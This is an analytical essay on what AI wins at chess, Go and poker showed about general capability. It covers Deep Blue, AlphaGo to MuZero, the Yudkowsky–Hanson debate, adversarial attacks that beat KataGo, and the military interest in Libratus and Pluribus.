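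Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, that IBM shut down its chess project soon after the win and that other chess projects lost their sponsors. Some people had expected the win to lead to an era when computers did jobs such as air traffic control, but a 2011 ChessBase news report said this era had "not quite materialized". In that report, Campbell said Deep Blue's builders had left out language, speech and vision because they didn't know what to do with them. A prediction in 1997 that AI as a whole was about to advance quickly would have been wrong for at least a decade.

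Machine learning was mostly responsible for AI's later advances, Campbell said in IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* (2022). He also recalled that the hardware of Deep Blue's time could not support the large neural networks that later proved so useful. The win therefore reflected one trend that mattered for AI generally, the growth of computing power, but people could follow that trend by looking at computer prices.

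Chess strongly supported only one conclusion, that machines would keep improving past the human level. Deep Blue's one-point victory left room for doubt, and in 2003 Kasparov still tied matches against two programs running on commercially available servers. Before long, a $50 program for a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters. Kasparov later wrote that humans and machines had been able to compete at chess for only a short time, and that a phone app could now be stronger than Deep Blue.

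### Why skill at chess misled people

Chollet explains the mistake as confusing a process with its product. General ability is enough to become good at chess, given time and practice, but being good at chess doesn't prove general ability, because there may be other ways to become good at the game. The inference usually works for people, who need general ability to learn chess, but Deep Blue's skill came from the general ability of its engineers.

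He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and so concludes that no task can demonstrate it unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range of problems. This is too strong as a claim about evidence, because a skill can be good evidence of general capability if narrow ways of achieving it are very hard to find. In 1958 it was reasonable to think that chess was such a skill, because no computer could search anything like 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue later searched that fast and excelled at chess without general capability.

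In 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, debated how general AI would have to become before it was dangerous. Ngo began by observing that systems much less general than people had expected kept meeting AI's "grand challenges". Chess was one of his examples, along with Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and predicting how proteins fold. After several such cases, another win by a specialist system should change beliefs about general capability very little.

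Ngo's list has a selection effect, however. Researchers tend to choose challenges with clear rules and measurable results, and those features also make them easier for narrow systems. The pattern may not hold for work that is harder to define or score.

Ngo expected it to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many other white-collar jobs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to cause a catastrophe, replied that he too could imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis first. He did not extend this to designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem. Both men allowed for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so such a proof doesn't help to decide between their views.

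### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Many AI researchers have a less charitable explanation for why people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence. In *Happy Deep Blue Day*, Davies (2006) complains that as soon as a program can do something, people no longer see it as a sign of intelligence. He adds that researchers joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". The writer Pamela McCorduck described the same habit, now called the "AI effect".

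The charge is fair against someone who denies that a machine has achieved anything, but not against someone who drops a test after learning that a machine can pass it without the ability it was supposed to measure. Hofstadter admitted that his published prediction was wrong, and he accepted that machines were overtaking people in some activities that had seemed to require intelligence. He then said he thought music and literature needed more than chess did, a claim that could also be proved wrong.

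McCarthy (1989) had already described chess programming as more of a sport and a business than a science, so he can't have invented that objection to explain away Deep Blue's victory. The philosopher John Searle held that human intelligence requires consciousness, and he compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. No chess result could have changed his mind, so he wasn't changing his standard to dismiss the win either, but his view also doesn't help in judging what a win should show.

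The plainest denial came from IBM, whose website answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that AI researchers had developed alpha-beta pruning and evaluation functions in the 1950s largely for problems like chess. He thought IBM was avoiding a label that had acquired a bad reputation, and he warned that if every successful branch of AI left the field, only the failures and untested ideas would remain. In Taylor and Bringsjord's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (1997), a pair of mailing-list posts, Larry Taylor compared IBM's answer to denying that the Wright brothers had achieved artificial flight because their aeroplane wasn't much like a bird. Korf and Taylor were right that Deep Blue was a success for AI, but a program can be a success for AI without having any general capability.

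Davis's review contains a subtler mistake. Davis thought Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to find the machine's weaknesses, and took this as proof that Hofstadter was right about the importance of abstraction. He added that the essential point would stand even if a later program overcame Kasparov's ability to do this. But if Kasparov's win was evidence for the point, a loss had to be at least some evidence against it.

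In February 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo was already asking what the next "arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested a computer that could fill in a tax form without triggering an audit, or one that could play Go.

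## What was Go expected to show, and what did it show?

Go looked like a better test of AI than chess because Deep Blue's approach did not work on it. Tree search needs an evaluation function, and Plaat explains that nobody managed to write a good one for Go. Strong players judge a position partly by its overall shape and often struggle to explain their reasons. A program that beat them would therefore have to learn this judgement, and it might then be able to learn other skills that nobody could write down. For this reason, Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, argued that AlphaGo was a more general advance than Deep Blue.

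### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. Given a board position, the policy network assigned a probability to each possible move, and the value network estimated who would win.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate strong players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It adjusted the network's weights until the network gave high probabilities to the moves those players had chosen. *AlphaGo*, a set of lecture slides (McAllester, 2017), reports that the network predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions it had not trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. Small gains in prediction made the program win much more often.

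A network that only imitates experts is unlikely to surpass them, so DeepMind then had the policy network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. DeepMind also used games of this kind to train the value network, which learned to predict the winner from a position partway through a game.

AlphaGo combined the networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising moves. Before each move, the program repeated these steps many times:

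1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position until reaching a position it has not yet examined.
2. Use the policy network to give a probability to each move available there.
3. Estimate the chance of winning from there, by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.
4. Use this estimate to update the average for every move along the path.

It then played the move it had tried most often. In simplified form, the rule for "most promising" is:

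score = average result so far + policy probability ÷ (1 + number of visits)

In a made-up example, the search has visited move A nine times, with an average result of 0.52, and the policy network gives A a probability of 0.60. A's score is 0.52 + 0.60 ÷ 10 = 0.58. Move B has one visit, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.20, so its score is 0.50 + 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.60. The search tries B next, although A has a slightly better average. As a move's visits accumulate, its score depends less on the policy network's probability and more on its average result.

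This approach is much closer to Herbert Simon's description of human thought as recognition plus selective search than Deep Blue's method was. Simon's idea about how to play well therefore proved more accurate than his forecast of when machines would do it. But a program that searches selectively may still only be able to play Go.

### How much of the win was hardware?

Brundage published his analysis the day before the match with Lee Sedol, when AlphaGo's main achievement was its win over Fan Hui. He found that win impressive, but argued that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before calling it a leap in AI.

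DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The weakest version had an Elo rating of about 2200 and the strongest was well over 3000, which is roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. A player rated 800 points higher should score about 99%. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs, though one from Facebook used 64 GPUs. He estimated that AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and one GPU was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen.

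Hardware wasn't necessarily responsible for the whole advance. Nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, so we don't know how much the extra hardware would have helped them. Brundage points out that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed every earlier program that used tree search, which is good evidence that the networks mattered.

Brundage's other adjustments concern what people put into the program. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games. A team of 15 to 20 people built it, including experts on Go programs, while Facebook had one or two people on its own Go program. Part of AlphaGo's search also relied on Go features that people had written by hand, so Hassabis contrasted it too sharply with Deep Blue. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari program to Go unchanged.

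He also extended the hardware trend from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes and got a rating of around 3500, close to Lee's. AlphaGo won the match, but DeepMind had been improving the program in other ways since it played Fan Hui, so the result is not a clean test of the projection.

Brundage said in advance that people should consider the methods more general than the Lee match could show if self-play alone turned out to be enough, or if the same kinds of network became superhuman at other games. DeepMind achieved both results within 21 months.

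### What DeepMind removed

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described superhuman performance "with no human input" as a long-standing ambition of AI research. DeepMind worked toward it by removing human contributions a few at a time.

| System | What DeepMind removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Human games and handcrafted Go features | The rules of Go, and a design that used the board's symmetry |
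| AlphaZero (December 2017) | Design and tuning specific to Go | The rules of each game |
| MuZero (November 2019) | Use of the rules when looking ahead | A game to practise on, with a score |

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that does both jobs, suggesting moves and predicting the winner. It starts with random weights and plays itself, using tree search to choose each move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that training tries to make small in AlphaZero, which learns in much the same way:

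loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The vector π gives the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and p gives the network's probability for each move. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by learning to predict what the search will choose. A better network then makes the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero was superhuman and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

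AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight training positions from it, which works because the position's value stays the same. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards, so DeepMind left this step out of AlphaZero. DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except that it scaled the amount of random exploration. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, 60–40.

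The result surprised people who knew how well fast search worked in chess. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) had argued in October that Stockfish would outsearch an AlphaGo-style program on equal hardware. When the result appeared, the commenter estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, which might have been enough to explain its margin. This explanation is a crude version of Brundage's adjustment, and it doesn't fit everything Silver and colleagues found. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and improved more with extra thinking time.

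Training also took a lot of hardware. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, but 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games throughout. One chip would have taken more than two years to generate as many games.

Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. That is true of the method, but not of the networks it produced. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so the network that beat Stockfish could not play Go. People also had to decide how to represent each game's board and moves. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence for DeepMind's 2016 claim that its learning methods were general purpose, at least across board games, but it is hardly any evidence of general capability in a single system.

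When AlphaZero looked ahead, it used the rules of the game to work out what each move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns to predict this instead. One part of MuZero turns the board or screen into a set of internal numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible move, and produces new numbers and a predicted reward. A third uses the numbers to predict good moves and the eventual result. By applying the second part repeatedly, MuZero can look several moves ahead without using the rules. The internal numbers only need to support good predictions and don't have to form a picture of the board.

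MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go. On the standard set of 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. But planning was less important in Atari than in Go. MuZero played Atari well even when it simulated only one step ahead, and it stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model of the Atari games may have been less accurate than its model of Go.

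MuZero's developers hoped that its method, which learns a game's rules instead of being given them, would help with real problems that have no perfect simulator. But MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is over ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A robot or a company can't practise for that long or fail that often, so learning the rules removes only part of the difficulty.

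### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", a sudden jump in which one AI system becomes far more capable than everything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought such a jump was likely at some point and would take weeks or hours. Hanson expected many companies to improve AI together, by accumulating knowledge and specialised parts.

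In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. The program got better when DeepMind threw away all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simple design. In about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI. He admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress, because events were more extreme than his view.

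Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought that doing most of the mental work in an economy would take complicated combinations of tools, so a broad AI would resemble a nation more than a firm. A nation's abilities grow steadily because they depend on many firms, even though a single firm can make a sudden leap in one product. He said the best evidence would be how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be.

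Given what was known in 2017, Hanson had the better argument about how much AlphaGo Zero should change people's minds. His view already allowed for sudden leaps in narrow products, so the result was only somewhat more likely if Yudkowsky was right. It was still some evidence for Yudkowsky, because Hanson had stressed the value of accumulated knowledge, and discarding that knowledge helped AlphaGo Zero.

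General-purpose language models have since provided a better test because, unlike Go programs, they are broad. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, notes that these models learn from a large share of everything people have written. The review does not count this in favor of either man, because neither had made a precise enough prediction. Still, GPT-4 would have surprised anyone who had expected broad AI to discard human knowledge as AlphaGo Zero did.

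Yudkowsky did better on simplicity. GPT-3 could do many different tasks, yet it was mostly one very large network of a standard design, arguably simpler than the original AlphaGo. This counts against Hanson, whose test was how complex the strongest broad systems are. Yudkowsky later said he had argued for something like this in the original debate, but the review found no clear statement of it there. In Hanson's favour, the review also cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes.

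The review favors Hanson most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Progress in the following decade depended on enormous increases in computing power, as Brundage's figures for AlphaGo might have led people to expect.

DeepMind's lead in Go did not last either. Yudkowsky had suggested that others couldn't build an AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. By 2019 outsiders had built several superhuman Go programs, including Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the free program KataGo. A Go program could become strong without human knowledge, but KataGo reintroduced some, such as an input that marks stones vulnerable to a standard capturing sequence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo's improvements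 together made it several orders of magnitude more efficient to train than ELF OpenGo.

Hanson was furthest off on the overall pace. He had estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries, which is very hard to defend given how far general-purpose models have come since. Whether foom will happen remains an open question. No AI system has overtaken the rest of the world in weeks, but Yudkowsky never said one would have by now.

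### Beyond the human level

Go provides stronger evidence than chess that machine ability doesn't stop at the human level. Deep Blue got most of its chess knowledge from people, and its margin over Kasparov was small. AlphaGo began by imitating people and still surpassed them. AlphaGo Zero surpassed them by more without any human games. Brundage wrote before the Lee match that human level is "not a magical stopping point", and Google DeepMind was still using game results as evidence for this in 2025. Such results rule out a general law that machines stop where people do, but they can't show that machines will surpass people at any particular task.

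Published figures on how fast programs cross the human range seem to conflict. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and reports that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They became superhuman in 2017, so crossing the range took at least 30 years. But Brundage suspected that people occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, because extra hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. In his account, Atari programs were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015.

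These figures cover different ranges of skill. Grace counts from beginners, while Brundage looked at progress near the top, where players are close in strength. Go programs were weak or middling players for decades, then spent only a few years near the level of the best professionals. Someone who judged the remaining gap by the previous thirty years of progress would have had little warning. Grace cautions that the early ratings are informed guesses, since few programs played in tournaments then.

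Her choice of 2017 depends on combining two results from that year. In May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match, but three games are too few to prove that it was better. In October, DeepMind reported that a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke. If the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would have won more than half, by the usual rating arithmetic.

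That arithmetic works only if a player who usually beats the champion also beats the people the champion beats. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary players, but it turned out to be false for some opponents of KataGo.

### How a weak program beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, whether or not it played Go well. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

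The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, ending the game when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary more points. This worked against KataGo playing without search, and the researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best humans. With ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good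 home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but ordinary amateurs easily beat the adversary. A single Elo rating for each player can't describe a loop like this.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo received a head start when he beat KataGo in 2026.

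The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo. This may have been an unfair advantage, because KataGo doesn't learn between games, whereas a human champion who lost a ring of stones once would be more careful in the next game. But Pelrine and others have also used the attack against programs the adversary never trained against. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though amateurs beat it easily.

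### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. This worked against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives their best reported results at a high search setting, with the undefended program for comparison.

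| Defence | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, 2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (KataGo, 2022) | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on positions from the attack (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on known positions taught KataGo to handle those positions but little else. One new adversary won with a larger, longer ring. Another exploited an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. That attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

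Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of its games to the last one. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and only 4% when it used 4,096. The defence made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but KataGo remained vulnerable.

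The third attempt tested whether KataGo misjudges large rings because its network builds up its view of the board from small patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top humans but still lost to the ring attack. They suspect self-play is the cause instead, since a program that plays only against itself may never need to explore such positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes tests of a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of this kind resisted the attack better but remained vulnerable.

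The researchers think the problem may be solvable. Defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the possibilities. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

### What "superhuman" should mean after KataGo

KataGo is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, reliably beating the best of them, but not against people who know about the rings. A claim that a program is superhuman therefore needs to specify what its opponents know and how long they have had to study it. Few reports of game wins include this information. The organisers of the Stratego match did better than most by encouraging Niemeijer to look for weaknesses, although 20 games is very little practice compared with what an adversary gets.

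Ordinary games were also a poor way to find the flaw. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before they did. A long winning record is very weak evidence about a program's worst mistakes, even though it is strong evidence about how the program usually performs.

Deep Blue had already shown that a program could beat the world chess champion without being good at anything else. The attacks showed that KataGo could beat the best human players and still lack a basic idea about Go. It could fail to recognise that a ring of stones was in danger. A person who could beat every professional would certainly recognise this, since Tseng and colleagues note that novices can learn the defence easily.

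## Did winning at poker lead to strategic ability outside poker?

There is little public evidence that the methods of the winning poker programs have worked outside games, although poker does resemble real conflict. Its players have to act without knowing everything that matters, which made it seem closer to real conflict than chess or Go. A general rarely knows where all the enemy's forces are, and a negotiator rarely knows the lowest price the other side would accept. After Pluribus beat the professionals, Fortune (2019) described poker as much closer to most real-world decisions than either board game.

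Because poker involves hidden information, the value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If someone bets heavily only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold, and the hand will win very little. A poker program therefore needs a probability for each action, whereas a chess program can play the same good move every time it reaches a given position.

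### Equilibrium and regret

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors are in equilibrium when each picks among the three options at random with equal probability.

An equilibrium strategy is especially useful in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Brown and Sandholm explain in their paper on Pluribus that a player who follows one there can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side. In rock-paper-scissors that player can't win on average either. But poker is complicated enough that people make mistakes, and an equilibrium player profits from them without needing to notice them.

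Libratus and Pluribus both got their strategies from a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. Its basic step is to keep a running total, called regret, for each action:

new regret = old regret + (what the action would have earned − what the current strategy earned on average)

One common rule, regret matching, then sets each action's probability in proportion to its regret, counting negative regret as zero. The table applies this to a made-up game of rock-paper-scissors, in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. The figures are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

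| Round | Program's probabilities | Opponent plays | Strategy's average payoff | Regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Paper | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Rock | −1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | Scissors | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

After the first round only scissors has a positive regret, so the program is certain to play scissors in the second, where it loses to rock. After the third round the regrets are equal, and the program returns to choosing each option a third of the time. The regrets end up equal here because the opponent played each option once, but normally the probabilities keep swinging. When two copies of a program learn against each other in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies they have used approaches an equilibrium.

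In poker, the program keeps regrets for every decision it might face. After each practice hand, it calculates what one player's other choices would have earned, which is the "counterfactual" part. It can do this because it plays copies of itself and can look up how they would have responded. A person at a real table never finds out how a rival would have responded to a larger bet.

### How the programs made poker small enough

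Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit. Brown and Sandholm (2017) therefore had their program Libratus practise on a simplified game that treated similar bets and similar hands as identical. For the last betting round, they sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. This gave Libratus a rough strategy for the whole game, which it replaced with a more detailed one as each hand neared its end.

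Looking ahead is harder in poker than in chess. A rock-paper-scissors player who looks one move ahead, assuming that the opponent will choose each option a third of the time, will value rock, paper and scissors at zero. The player might then play rock every time, and the opponent could win with paper. Libratus reduced this danger by calculating to the end of the hand and checking that its new strategy gave the opponent little or no advantage compared with the old one. That would have taken too long with six players, so Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead but allowed for each player continuing in any of four ways, three of which leaned towards folding, calling and raising respectively.

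### Bluffing without reading minds

Frank Pfenning, who headed Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, thought bluffing made the Libratus result so significant. The program calculated a strategy from the rules, and that strategy included bluffs. Sandholm said bluffing was "not really programmed in" (Eadicicco, 2017, *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*), although it looks like a psychological skill because the bluffer wants someone else to believe something false.

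For example, in a simplified final round of betting, the pot holds $100. Ann is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Bob's hand beats only the worthless one. Ann can bet $100 or check, which means staying in without betting. If she bets, Bob can fold or pay $100 to see her cards.

Calling wins Bob $200 when Ann is bluffing and costs him $100 when she isn't, so he breaks even if a third of her bets are bluffs. Ann should therefore bet every strong hand and half of her worthless ones, which earns her an average of $75 a hand. If she bluffed more, Bob could profit by always calling. If she never bluffed, he could always fold when she bet, and she would average $50. Bob should call half the time, because a bluff then earns Ann nothing on average.

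This calculation doesn't use anything about what Bob believes, fears or has noticed. Pluribus did something similar on a much larger scale. It worked out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, so that its overall pattern stayed unpredictable, and then took the action for the hand it held. Darren Elias, a professional who lost to it, told Facebook (2019) that people try to mix their actions in the same way but can't do it randomly and consistently enough. Pluribus didn't adjust to its opponents' habits, so although its bluffs are good evidence that it could calculate probabilities, they are almost no evidence that it understood people.

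### How strong was the evidence?

Researchers measure poker results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. The standard errors in the table indicate how much luck could have changed each win rate.

| Match | Hands | Big blinds won per 1,000 hands | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | About 40, inferred from the p-value | 0.0002 |
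| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the program had no advantage. Libratus's p-value is calculated as if the hands were independent, which isn't quite true when players are studying their opponent. Even so, the margin was large, and Libratus beat each of the four professionals.

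Pluribus has a weaker claim to be superhuman than Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck, and a one-sided test of whether the program was winning. An ordinary 95% interval for the main match runs from about −1 to 97 big blinds per 1,000 hands, which just includes zero. The match against single professionals supports the claim that Pluribus was profitable. But Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best player of this form of poker, lost only 5 big blinds per 1,000 hands in a later test, with a standard error of 10, so he may have been as good as Pluribus.

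Carnegie Mellon University reported that each night of the match, a supercomputer repaired the three weaknesses in Libratus that the professionals had exploited most. The professionals could not exploit a major weakness for long, so the match is a poor guide to how Libratus would have done without the repairs.

Pluribus needed much less computation than Libratus. Computing its rough strategy took 12,400 core hours, worth about $144 at 2019 cloud prices, and it played on two processors. Libratus took more than 15 million core hours, about 1,200 times as much, according to Business Chief's *Pentagon spends $10mn on poker playing AI Libratus*. The two figures may not cover the same work, but the difference is so large that better algorithms must explain much of it. This was progress in solving games with hidden information. Its usefulness elsewhere depended on people finding problems similar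 enough to poker.

### What people said would follow

Sandholm told Eadicicco that the algorithms would work for any game with hidden information, and he counted business negotiations, military planning, cybersecurity, finance and some kinds of medical treatment as games. He said companies now had a strong reason to start using the algorithms. Pfenning imagined a smartphone that would negotiate the best price on a new car. Lincoln Daily News' *Machine beats humans for the first time in poker* reported that companies around the world asked about using Libratus's algorithm.

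Two years later Facebook said that researchers might be able to model fraud prevention, cybersecurity and harmful content in a similar way. But when Quartz asked Brown, who by then worked at Facebook, which applications might interest the company, he said that "at the end of the day, this is a poker bot" and called the project pure research.

The people making the larger claims often had a financial interest in them. Brown and Sandholm disclosed that they part-owned two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which held exclusive licences to the laboratory's earlier game-solving code. Strategic Machine worked on poker, other gaming, business and medicine, while Strategy Robot worked on defence and intelligence. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from customers, though they don't make the claims false.

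### What anyone has documented

The US military is the best-documented customer. Sandholm founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt his laboratory's methods for government uses such as war games. That August, the company received a two-year Army contract worth up to $10 million, in support of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that buys commercial technology. Simonite (2019) found the contract in public records and reported it in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon*.

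Headlines overstated the Pentagon's contract for Libratus. Business Chief's said the Pentagon was spending $10 million, but that was the contract's upper limit. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* describes the work as investigating how to apply the algorithms to military simulations. The contract shows that officials thought the idea worth trying. It would be much better evidence of strategic ability outside poker if the Army had said afterwards that the software improved its planning.

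No such account seems to be public. Sandholm wouldn't discuss specific projects, though he said the software could handle simulated decisions about where to place military units. The Defense Innovation Unit declined to comment and the Army didn't respond, according to a longer extract from Simonite's story in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. The Army Research Office had also given Sandholm's laboratory more than $100,000 a year, but Quartz reported that his grant was for using game theory to steer the evolution of living organisms, for example to defeat disease.

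The Air Force now uses an AI system called WarMatrix in war games. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes a two-week exercise with more than 150 participants that ended in March 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix* lists OpenAI and Nvidia among the project's partners. Neither the exercise nor the partnerships show that WarMatrix uses poker methods, so it would be a mistake to count it as a descendant of Libratus.

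A lack of public results is stronger evidence of failure in some fields than in others. Armies keep useful planning tools secret, so the absence of published results is only weak evidence that Strategy Robot's software failed. A phone that negotiated car prices would be hard to hide, and nearly ten years later no well-known product does this with Libratus's methods. Another of Sandholm's companies, Optimized Markets, used his laboratory's research to help sell advertising campaigns. But by 2017 he had studied automated negotiation for 27 years and poker for only 12, so the company may have used little of his poker research.

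### Where the theory stops

Sandholm's claim applied only to situations that someone could model as a game. The algorithms start with a complete set of rules, actions and payoffs. For many of the uses he listed, working these out is a large part of the problem.

Even with a complete description, the guarantee against losing on average covers only two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show the difficulty. In this game, three players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any equal spacing is an equilibrium. On a clock face, one player might plan for 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and stand at 12. Another might plan for 1, 5 and 9 and stand at 5, and the last might plan for 2, 6 and 10 and stand at 6. Each has followed an equilibrium strategy, but the players at 5 and 6 are next to each other.

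Pluribus won at a six-player game anyway, so the methods can work where the guarantee doesn't apply. But poker may be an unusually easy case. Facebook pointed out that poker players have little opportunity to communicate or collude, and that self-play fails in some very simple coordination games. Allies in a war and firms in a market can make deals, and breaking up an alliance may matter more than any single move.

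Shared interests cause a similar problem even with only two players. A buyer and a seller both lose if they fail to agree on a price that would suit them both, so their negotiation isn't zero-sum. When two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Copies of one program can settle on a convention during practice, but a stranger may follow a different one. Facebook itself described two-player zero-sum interactions as very rare in real life.

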